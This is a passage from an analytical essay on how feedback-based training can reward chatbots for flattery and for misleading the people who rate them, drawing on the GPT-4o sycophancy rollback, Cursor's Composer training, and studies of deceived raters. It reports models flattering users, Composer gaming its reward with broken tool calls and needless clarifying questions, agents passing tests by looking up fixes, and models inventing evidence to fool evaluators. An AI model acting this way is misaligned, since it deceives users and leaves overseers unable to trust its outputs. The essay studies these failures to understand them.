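Noticing flattery also takes time. If a user has a 2% chance of recognizing it in any one reply, the chance of recognizing it at least once in 50 replies is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. By the time the user does, any thumbs-up they gave earlier replies has already been recorded.

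Even when users do lose trust, their ratings may not correct the training. Suppose users who trust a chatbot would rate a plain reply 6 out of 10 and a flattering one 7. Once most replies are flattering, they believe less of what the chatbot tells them, and the ratings fall to 4 and 5. Because the loss of trust lowers both ratings equally, the flattering reply is still rated a point higher, and a reward model that compares replies from the same period keeps scoring it higher. Users who once got plain replies they rated 6 now get flattering ones they rate 5. An A/B test can detect this loss because it compares whole versions of the chatbot, but only if trust falls before the test ends.

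All this explains how the same people could approve of each reply and reject the pattern, but it is less certain that they did. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if one in a thousand had complained, that would have been 500,000 people. OpenAI says it watched usage and feedback over the weekend, but it did not publish the thumbs-up rate. Most users may still have liked the new model on the day the company withdrew it. The protest shows that many people noticed and disliked the flattery, but not that the public changed its mind.

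### A noticed case and the unnoticed ones

The episode is good evidence that users' approval can select for a harmful trait in a major commercial product. OpenAI did not want that trait, since its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Approval was both a reward in training and the reason for the release, and many of the people who clicked a thumb probably did not know they were influencing either.

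But if the argument is right, training should also favor influence that people don't notice, and users noticed the flattery within days. The flattery was blunt, like the farewells of the model Meta trained on heart reactions. The thumbs-up reward seems to have promoted whatever pleased people in the moment, whether or not they would notice the influence.

A milder change might have lasted. If the chance of recognizing flattery in a single reply were 0.2% instead of 2%, only about one user in ten would have recognized it after 50 replies. A gradual change would be even harder to notice, because users would see no sudden difference from the week before. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and users might not have complained if the change had been spread across all of them. The April case cannot show whether such unnoticed changes have happened, because it came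 to light only when people complained.

### Agreement that people take for good advice

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied whether chatbots approve of what users have done. This form of sycophancy is harder to check than agreement with a false fact. They tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and compared the models' responses with people's where they had human answers.

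In the main result, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This appears to mean percentage points, because the human rate in one comparison was zero, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. That comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had ruled against the writer in every post, while the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would have been about 87%. On statements that mentioned harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the models' rate was 47%.

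The rates for advice and harmful acts exclude the majority of replies, which took no explicit side. For the median model, the advice rate is based on replies to 885 of 3,027 questions. An earlier version of the study, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, also calculated explicit endorsements as a share of all replies. By that measure, most models still endorsed people's actions more often than humans did on the advice questions, but two did so less often.

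This study tested the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which predates the April update. This milder sycophancy was therefore common in models that people used without a comparable outcry. The study does not trace it to thumbs data, and it could have other causes. Fortune (2026) quotes a 2024 Anthropic paper that attributes sycophancy partly to human preference judgments, which instructed raters also provide.

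Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference approval made, in points on a seven-point scale.

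| Rating | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would use this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also had more trust in the approving chatbot's ability and honesty. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read approving responses apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

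The experiments give only indirect evidence on whether people could tell that a chatbot was flattering them, because each participant used only one version and nobody asked them directly. Cheng and colleagues report that participants frequently called the sycophantic models "objective," "fair" or "honest." "Frequently" overstates the result in the 2025 version of their paper, where 7% of participants with the approving chatbot described it as objective or unbiased in their written impressions, against 8% with the disapproving one, a difference that was not significant. Cheng and colleagues call this analysis limited, since a person may sense flattery and not write it down. It does suggest that approval did little to make a chatbot seem less fair.

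In the second experiment, half the participants were told that the reply came from a person and half that it came from an AI. They trusted the supposed AI less and rated its reply lower, but its approval changed their judgment of the dispute about as much as a supposed person's did. A user can be wary of chatbots in general and still not notice how a particular answer influences them.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified, whatever the user had done, so someone who had behaved well could be scolded. They did not include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies for approval. When the alternative is criticism that may be undeserved, a half-point gap in quality ratings looks small, and it suggests that many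 people will accept criticism from a chatbot. But a reward model trained on enough ratings can learn a difference of that size.

Flattery can harm people outside the conversation. If a chatbot convinces a man that he owes his sister no apology, part of the harm falls on her, and she cannot rate the response. The selection argument concerns influence that users don't notice, but even a user who notices every influence may give a good rating to advice that harms someone else.

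### OpenAI's position since the rollback

In its May post, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to block a launch over a model's behavior even when A/B results look good. Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it had changed how it uses feedback, but did not explain how. It said it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people do what they came for, and that it was working on measures of long-term usefulness. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

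In the same statement, OpenAI says it tracks whether people come back daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. This could detect flattery that users grow tired of. It would miss the kind that Cheng and colleagues studied if people act on their stated intentions, because participants were more willing to use the approving chatbot again. Users also have no reason to stay away over bad advice if they never find out it was bad.

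In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chatbot that leaves people surer of themselves and less aware of the other side of a quarrel weakens that ability.

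*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage directly relevant to the April failure. The passage criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what a person really wants. In one example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility, but the user decides whether to send it.

Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, and the old one did not prevent the April update. The Spec describes the behavior OpenAI wants, but the rewards and their weights determine much of how the model behaves. If a user gave a thumbs-up to a well-written angry email before sending it, the rating would still reward the model for helping and would not reflect any regret the user felt later.

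## Cursor: retraining a coding model on its users' behavior every five hours

A programmer who accepts bad code is more likely to discover the mistake than someone who sends an angry email, because the program may crash. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, trains its own model, Composer, on what programmers do after the agent responds. The March 2026 post *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a process that can release a new version every five hours. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor announced, and renamed the product Grok Build, according to *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026).

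### One turn of the loop

Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands in the user's own project, while the editor records how the user responds. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these sessions, turns the users' responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters. If the new version shows no significant decline on a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark, CursorBench, Cursor releases it to people who let the editor choose their model. Their behavior is then used in the next cycle.

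Cursor releases new versions frequently so that nearly all the data comes from the version in training. Reactions to an older version are a poor guide to what a newer one should change, and training on them makes it easier to push a habit past the point where it helps.

Jackson and colleagues do not fully describe the reward, but Cursor's measures of quality suggest what it may contain. Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two that Cursor uses in A/B tests. One is the share of the agent's code that remains in the project after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message. Moving on to another feature counts as a strong sign of success, and pasting in an error report counts as a reliable sign of failure.

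In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no baselines or margins of error. If the percentages are relative, an edit persistence rate of 80% would have risen to about 82%. The first two measures probably overlap with the reward, so the test has the same weakness as OpenAI's test of the flattering GPT-4o.

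### When doing nothing is the safe choice

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, a feature that suggests the next edit while a person types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain it with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, then

expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

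so the model should stay silent whenever p is below 25%. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer. Here the designers wanted a safe way for the model to do nothing. In Composer's training, the model found two that they did not want.

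The first involved tool calls, the formatted requests Composer uses to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. For example, if success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a hard task has a 20% chance of success, a real attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while a broken call brings no penalty.

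Discarding examples with broken calls could indirectly make those calls more probable. Training makes failed attempts less probable, and the probability they lose has to go to other outputs. Broken calls could gain some of it and, because their examples were discarded, never lose any. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer made broken calls "deliberately", but this process requires no plan. They fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

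The second exploit looked more like good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not be punished for code it had not written. Asking a question is sometimes the right response, just as it is sometimes right for Tab to suggest nothing. But Tab's reward favors a suggestion again once p passes 25%, whereas a quirk in Composer's reward meant that the incentive to avoid editing never reversed. Without a fix, the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues say they caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize the rate, though they do not describe the quirk or the new formula.

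Frequent releases can make such a drift hard to see. If each version made 1% fewer edits than the one before, a test that compared only consecutive versions might not distinguish any of the changes from noise. But with a release every five hours, 33 such changes in a week would reduce edits by 28%. Comparing each release with a fixed older version would reveal the decline.

### Whether the exploits influenced anyone

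The broken tool calls worked by exploiting a gap in the data pipeline. Users got worse help and may well have noticed and complained, but Cursor discarded the examples that would have brought their complaints into training. In the formula g − d × c, the chance of noticing, d, could have been high, but it made no difference because the penalty, c, never reached the reward. This is reward hacking, but it is a poor example of influence that succeeds because people don't notice it.

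The needless questions did change what users experienced, but someone who asks for a change to a payment page and gets a question about currencies may take the question as a sign of careful work. As with ChatGPT's flattery, the pattern was visible only across many sessions.

Even so, the exploit did not depend on fooling anyone, because the model was not penalized for code it didn't write, whatever the user thought of its question. If users mistook the question for care, that could have helped only by reducing complaints, and Jackson and colleagues do not report how users reacted. It is plausible that the effect went unnoticed, but nobody has confirmed it.

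### Unforgiving users and a large "if"

Jackson and colleagues concede that reward hacking is a bigger risk when the model trains on a live product, but argue that it is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, reward hacking just raises the model's score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving."

Independent evidence supports this. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real participants with 31 language models playing users. The simulated users were too cooperative and gave uniformly more positive feedback than the real ones. The tasks came from a customer-service benchmark, but programmers with a deadline are unlikely to be more patient than the study's participants.

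However, an unforgiving user raises the penalty (c) without raising the chance of noticing (d). A programmer who would be furious about a security hole gives no negative feedback until they find it.

The other half of the argument is that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher is by definition better. That is true only because it assumes the reward is accurate, and both exploits occurred because the reward was not. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, doubts that any fixed reward can stay accurate for long. It argues that every check on a coding agent is a stand-in for what a person wants, and that training widens the gap between the two.

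Its own experiments show the problem arising even with automated tests, which seem much harder to fool than people. Some agents passed by looking up the published fix. After the team filtered out unreliable tasks and monitored the agents' behavior, the share of tasks solved by such hacks fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved properly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Good monitoring can therefore greatly reduce hacking, at least of the kinds it looks for.

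Jackson and colleagues add that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report," but somebody has to notice the hack first. They say monitoring caught the needless questions but do not say how they discovered the broken calls. The rate of editing is easy to count, while a subtler habit might not change any metric the company tracks.

### Feedback within the hour

Most sessions are short, so Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a flaw surfaces weeks later, the reward for the edit has already shaped later versions of the model. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. That result can still contain a fault that nobody notices for months.

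Suppose Composer writes a program that imports customer records. If the program stops with an error message when a record is malformed, the user pastes the error into the chat, which Heule and Katz's measure counts as failure. If the program silently skips the record, the user moves on, which counts as success, and discovers at the end of the quarter that customers are missing. Training on these signals would favor the silent version, much as training favored suppressed error messages in Lang and colleagues' example. Nobody has reported that Composer does this, but an ordinary reward could produce it.

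Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, show that how long code survives is weak evidence of whether it is correct. They followed lines of code written by people and by AI agents in 182 open-source projects for up to 13 months. The two kinds of code did not differ significantly in how soon someone changed or deleted it. Yet within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the people's. The fixes came fastest in the first few weeks, too late to affect a reward settled within an hour.

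The difference between agents' code and people's is uncertain. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, applied Xia and Miller's design to 215 projects and found that the result on bug fixes depended on how they classified the purpose of later changes. In most of their analyses, code from agents that a developer supervised lasted at least as long as human code. But the objection about delay requires only that some faults appear after the reward, not that agents write worse code than people.

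Rahman and colleagues' work also suggests that any count of kept edits can mislead. In one comparison, including third-party and machine-generated files raised the share of human lines that someone later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%. Much of this distortion cancels out in an A/B test because the same count applies to both groups. Such counts are riskier in training, because a model rewarded for kept code might learn to write code that people seldom change, including code too tangled to change safely.

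Cursor's early adopters did end up with more complex code. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller et al., 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. The gains in speed vanished after two months, but warnings from automated code checks stayed about 30% higher and complexity about 42% higher. Much of the rise in warnings came from having more code. These projects adopted Cursor by March 2025, when it relied on models from other companies, so the study cannot show what Composer's training does. It does show that problems with AI-written code can outlast the benefits that users see first.

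### Why kept code is still the better signal

Despite these faults, code that a person has run and kept is better evidence than approval of a conversation or the further messages Chai rewarded, mainly because programs face checks that do not depend on the user's judgment. A compiler rejects invalid code, and a failed test exposes a mistake the programmer had overlooked. These checks raise d without making anyone more perceptive. No similar check catches a chatbot's error when it wrongly assures a man that he owes his sister no apology.

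Programmers also have to live with the code they accept. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that people who are responsible for an outcome will correct flawed suggestions, and that the corrected code is better training data than a rating. They tested this on Tencent Cloud's code-completion tool. The system marked the code before and after the cursor, waited until the programmer had moved elsewhere, and collected the code between the marks. A second model trimmed this to a suitable length, and the completion model learned to produce it. Users' acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

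Acceptance is an immediate reaction too, so this result does not prove that the code had fewer faults. Dong and colleagues call the code programmers leave behind "irrefutable ground truth", which is too strong because some of it will need fixing later. But a correction, unlike a thumbs-up, shows what the answer should have been.

Code also leaves a record that a company can check later. Xia and Miller could trace a bug fix back to the line it changed and the edit that introduced that line. Cursor could in principle do the same six months after an edit and reassess it. If a user follows a chatbot's tax advice in April and is fined in October, no such record links the fine to the advice.

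Late corrections are poorly suited to a five-hour loop, because the model could be replaced up to 864 times in 180 days. They would be more useful for training a separate reward model, or for checking whether edits that look good after an hour still look good later.

The advantage shrinks when nobody checks the code. In Xia and Miller's data, each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of changes a project merged without review was associated with agents' lines needing changes about 6% more often, relative to human lines. This is a correlation, and projects that review less may differ in other ways. Smith describes verification as the biggest bottleneck now that agents work in parallel. If programmers accept changes without running them, their acceptances are little more informative than thumbs-up ratings.

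## Paid expert raters compared with unaware users

A company that distrusts its users' reactions can hire people to judge answers instead. Paid raters know that they are rating, follow instructions, and can earn more for being accurate, so they should catch mistakes in answers that an unaware user would thank the chatbot for. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first human study of whether a model can learn to mislead such raters under what the researchers considered standard training. Their models did learn to, although other researchers have since found serious faults in how the training worked.

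### Evaluators with every reason to be careful

The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model received a question about a long passage, with two possible answers, and argued for the one it chose. In the programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a set problem. Wen and colleagues could therefore compare how often the output was right with how often people believed it was.

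The researchers hired 35 readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and 10 engineering and computer science students who knew Python. Everyone first practiced on ten examples, and they dropped people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers had ten minutes, could write and run their own tests, and earned up to $9. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

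These evaluators tested the models but did not train them. In the reading task, one reward model imitated earlier human verdicts on similar arguments. The other was more general and learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two chatbots. In the programming task, the model earned a reward when its program passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

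| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts on all outputs | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, readers judged the answers correctly less than half the time. The chance that a reader withheld approval from a wrong answer, which is d in the formula g − d × c, fell from 59% to 35%.

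Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness does not explain the result. Error rates rose for most evaluators (71% to 90%, depending on the setup), not just a few gullible ones.

The payment scheme rewarded accuracy but also encouraged programmers to hide their doubts, which is a poor habit in people who check a persuasive model. A programmer who claimed full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who admitted being unsure earned $2. A pure guess stated with full confidence therefore earned $5 on average. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities.

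### How wrong answers became convincing

The reading model's answers contained invented evidence both before and after training, but the earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later ones looked like research. On a question about open-access publishing, the trained model's argument for the wrong answer included made-up economic figures, which the evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing. Before training, the model's arguments also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments stuck to one answer, used quotations that seemed to support it, and contained subtler logical errors.

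The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas the untrained model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. The trained model also avoided the kinds of mistakes people look for first, and its code was harder to read. In one case, its program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easy to find.

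Both tasks combined hidden facts with persuasive argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, perhaps 3,750 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. A reader with three minutes might never reach the sentence that refuted an answer, even though it was on the screen. Evaluators had a reason to look for mistakes because they knew they were rating, but they did not know where to look.

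Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding an answer only if it was right and a program only if it passed every test. Accuracy rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs increased much less than under the flawed rewards. In the reading task, the models' arguments stayed unconvincing because training didn't reward convincing ones, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In the programming task, evaluators' confidence became a better guide to whether they were right. This suggests that the harm came from rewarding outputs for looking right, since reinforcement learning that rewarded correctness largely avoided it.

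### The story the model could not read

The claim that this was standard training has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut each passage to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the reading model. According to GPT-4o, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the reading model usually had to guess. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could favor only arguments that sounded good.

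Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but supplied the full passages, used a newer Llama model that could handle them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near chance in the original study. When they shortened the passages again but kept the new model, it learned little, though accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The fall in the original study therefore depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

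Wen's team told the critics that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also work with limited information. That is a reasonable defense of a reward model that cannot check everything, but a weaker one of training a model to answer questions about a story it has not read. The code also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited solution length, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment.

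They also did not repeat the human study, so they showed that better training produced more right answers, but not whether the remaining wrong ones became more convincing. Both could happen at once. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, as in the rerun, while approval of wrong answers rises from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would first approve 24 of the 51 wrong ones and later 20 of the 28 wrong ones, so fewer errors would get through even though each would be harder to catch.

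The criticism is about how the misleading answers arose, not how people responded to them. Evaluators had the full passage, knew their task and could earn more by judging correctly, yet they still approved most of the trained model's wrong answers. The study is therefore good evidence that instructed raters can be fooled, but much weaker evidence that ordinary training produces models that fool them.

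The 2024 percentages can't be taken as rates for current systems, because they came from two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, and the reading results came from training that a competent company would have corrected. Current models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but they work on problems where their remaining mistakes are harder for people to recognize.

### Newer models, experts and AI assistants

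Later experiments show that careful people still have trouble with persuasive models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology. In one condition, meant to imitate the position of an RLHF rater, the judge talked with a single adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for an assigned answer whether or not it was right. Accuracy was 51% before the exchange and 49% after. When two copies of the model argued for opposite answers, accuracy rose from 41% to 58%. Adding an opponent evidently helps, although 58% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

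Paying people for accuracy does not remove the problem either. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues' *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), quiz takers earned rewards for correct answers while chatting with a partner who might mislead them. They gave the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for it, and 35.4% of the time when the partner was a person paid to persuade them. Some would have chosen the wrong answer anyway, and Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on. In both experiments, researchers told the model which side to argue, so the results show how a persuasive model can affect a judge but don't show what a model would learn from training on ratings.

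Expertise helps raters catch AI errors, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted. Experts may also skip checks that take only a minute. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten researchers tested a question-answering system in their own fields. All of them compared its answers with the papers, but only one set out to check whether its citations were correct.

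A rating can still be better than the decision that accompanies it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who saw a biased answer from a model often failed to improve their diagnosis or made it worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. Yet they were more likely to rate such answers neutral or negative. The estimates are very imprecise, but they suggest that a person can sense that an answer is poor without being able to correct it, and training a reward model requires only the rating.

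Companies can also give raters an AI assistant that looks for errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, with raters who fact-checked Gemini's answers. On the examples where the assistant was least confident, showing raters only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when its verdict was right, and did not lower their accuracy when it was wrong. Also showing them the verdict and reasoning led them to follow wrong verdicts. Once the pool of raters had more practice, quotations no longer helped, and an assistant that also showed its reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

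*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem among 416 raters across a wider range of tasks. The table shows how often groups of three raters reached the right answer by majority or plurality vote on questions that the assisting model got wrong on its own.

| Assistant | Raters alone | Raters with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, which listed up to three possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% |
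| Gemini, which split the task into steps | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On questions the model got right, raters with an assistant became more accurate, so their overall accuracy changed by only a few points. The researchers caution that these comparisons don't prove the assistants caused the differences. A small change in average accuracy can hide the loss that matters most for training. If the assistant misses the same errors as the model, raters stop objecting to those errors, and training loses the feedback that would have corrected them.

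Raters who do their own research may still trust wrong answers. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right. After searching online, participants became more confident in the model's answers, even when they were wrong. In a separate experiment, reading arguments for both sides made people more accurate on questions the model got wrong, but not overall.

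### What each group can see

Paid raters and users differ in other ways besides whether they know they are rating. People who vote on public comparison sites share some features with each group.

| | Paid raters | Voters on comparison sites | Users of a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Written guidelines, often practice | Choose the better answer | None |
| Time | Set by the employer | As much as they like, often little | As much as they like, often little |
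| Pay for accuracy | Possible | None | None |
| Means of checking | Tools and reference texts, if provided | A rival answer beside the first | Own knowledge, and later experience |
| Stake in the answer | Usually none beyond pay | Varies, from a real need to a test question | Often a real need |
| What the model knows about them | Usually nothing | The conversation so far | The conversation, and sometimes earlier chats |
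| Amount of feedback | Limited by cost | Millions of votes | Potentially every conversation |
| Likeness to real use | Depends on the task | Fairly close | Real use |

A model can tailor its influence to a person only if it knows something about them. A user who asks about a quarrel reveals how they write, what they fear and which side they hope the model will take. If the product has memory, the model may also have months of their earlier chats. Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, and the model writes those answers before a rater is assigned.

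Suppose statistics persuade half of all people 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and personal stories do the reverse. A model with no information about its rater succeeds 50% of the time with either style, while one that can tell the groups apart succeeds 90% of the time. This is why the chatbot trained on simulated users could single out the 2% who rewarded harmful answers, and why it would have trouble doing the same with a rater who never talks to it.

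Anonymity protects raters only against influence that must be tailored to the individual. It does not protect them against an invented statistic that convinces nearly everyone, and the trained model in the reading task used such tactics. It also protects them less when they chat with the model, as the quiz takers did, because each question can reveal what they doubt and the next reply can address that doubt, honestly or not. A rater playing an assigned character reveals less, but the model can still learn from how the person playing it responds.

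Flattery is another reason to prefer outside raters. A woman enjoys praise for her business plan, but a stranger who reads the exchange has no reason to. Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own questions also supports using outside raters, though it concerns shared misconceptions rather than vanity.

### What users know and raters do not

Outside raters are detached, but they know less than the user about the user's situation. Someone who asks for a letter to a landlord knows whether the landlord is a friend, whether the rent was late before, and whether the tone is right, while a rater has to guess. *Online vs Offline* (2024) compared ratings by people who had chatted with four social chatbots with ratings by outsiders who read the conversations. The outsiders hardly agreed with one another, and most of the differences between chatbots in the participants'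 ratings were absent from theirs.

*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports that a single outsider's judgment of how satisfied the user was had a reliability of 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the pooled judgment of several outsiders reached 0.69. But reliability measures whether outsiders agree with one another. They could all rate a letter to a landlord as excellent without realizing that it would offend the landlord.

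AI judges also miss much of what bothers users. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 26 models could predict if users of a large Chinese assistant, who had agreed to share their logs, had reacted well or badly in a conversation. Half the reactions were good and half bad, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 75.3% but recognized only 61.5% of the bad reactions. The most common complaint in the data was that answers were too long.

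Users also experience the consequences of the answers they accept. A traveler who follows bad directions to the wrong station may come back and say so, while a paid rater who approved the same directions never finds out they were wrong. This advantage exists only when the consequence reaches the training data, so it is stronger for code that crashes right away than for advice that fails months later.

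The last advantage of unaware users is their independence from the company. If guidelines tell raters to prefer thorough answers, a conscientious rater will give high marks to a page of caveats, and training will produce more of them. A user who wanted one sentence can complain. But guidelines can also protect people, for example by telling raters to mark down answers that help with a theft, even if the user would have welcomed the help. Paid raters suit questions with a checkable answer or a rule that should hold for everyone, while users are better judges of whether an answer met their own need. Neither group can reliably judge whether an argument has misled it.

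### Voters on public comparison sites

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the best-known site for comparing AI models. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes it, a visitor types a question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one model, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterward. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025. The votes determine a public ranking that AI companies watch closely.

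Like paid raters, voters know they are judging, but nobody trains them or pays them to be right. They bring their own questions, as users do, although some come only to test the models. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data reflect who chooses to visit the site and who then chooses to vote.

Seeing two answers gives voters a check that users of a single chatbot lack. If one answer says that a medicine is safe with alcohol and the other says it is not, the voter knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The comparison also exposes flattery if only one model flatters, but it does not reveal a mistake that both models make or a way of pleasing people that both have learned.

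Votes are clearly associated with how an answer looks. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) studied Compar:IA, a similar site backed by the French government, and found that winning was most consistently associated with bold text and a varied vocabulary. Both may be signs of a careful answer, so the association does not prove that voters were fooled. But *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), citing earlier research, concludes that such votes favor answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce factual accuracy or honesty. Evaluators in research studies can have the same weakness. Those in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formal language and the number of citations.

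These votes can affect far more people than the visitors who cast them. Wen and colleagues trained a general reward model on 38,716 comparisons made by Chatbot Arena voters, and paid readers accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers from the model trained with it. Because the reward model never saw the passages, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the voters' preferences from the effect of the missing text. It does show that a company cannot assume its paid evaluators will catch errors missed by a reward model trained on strangers' votes.

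## Knowing that one is rating and noticing influence

Paid raters and voters on comparison sites know that they are judging a model, yet many still approve answers that mislead them. People can therefore know that they are rating an answer without noticing that it is influencing them. A company could use an on-screen message to tell users that they are raters, but it is less clear whether this would also help them notice influence.

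### Four combinations

People can have either kind of awareness without the other.

| | Notices the influence | Does not notice it |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows that reactions train the model** | A paid rater marks an answer down for flattering the user | A paid rater believes an invented statistic and approves the answer |
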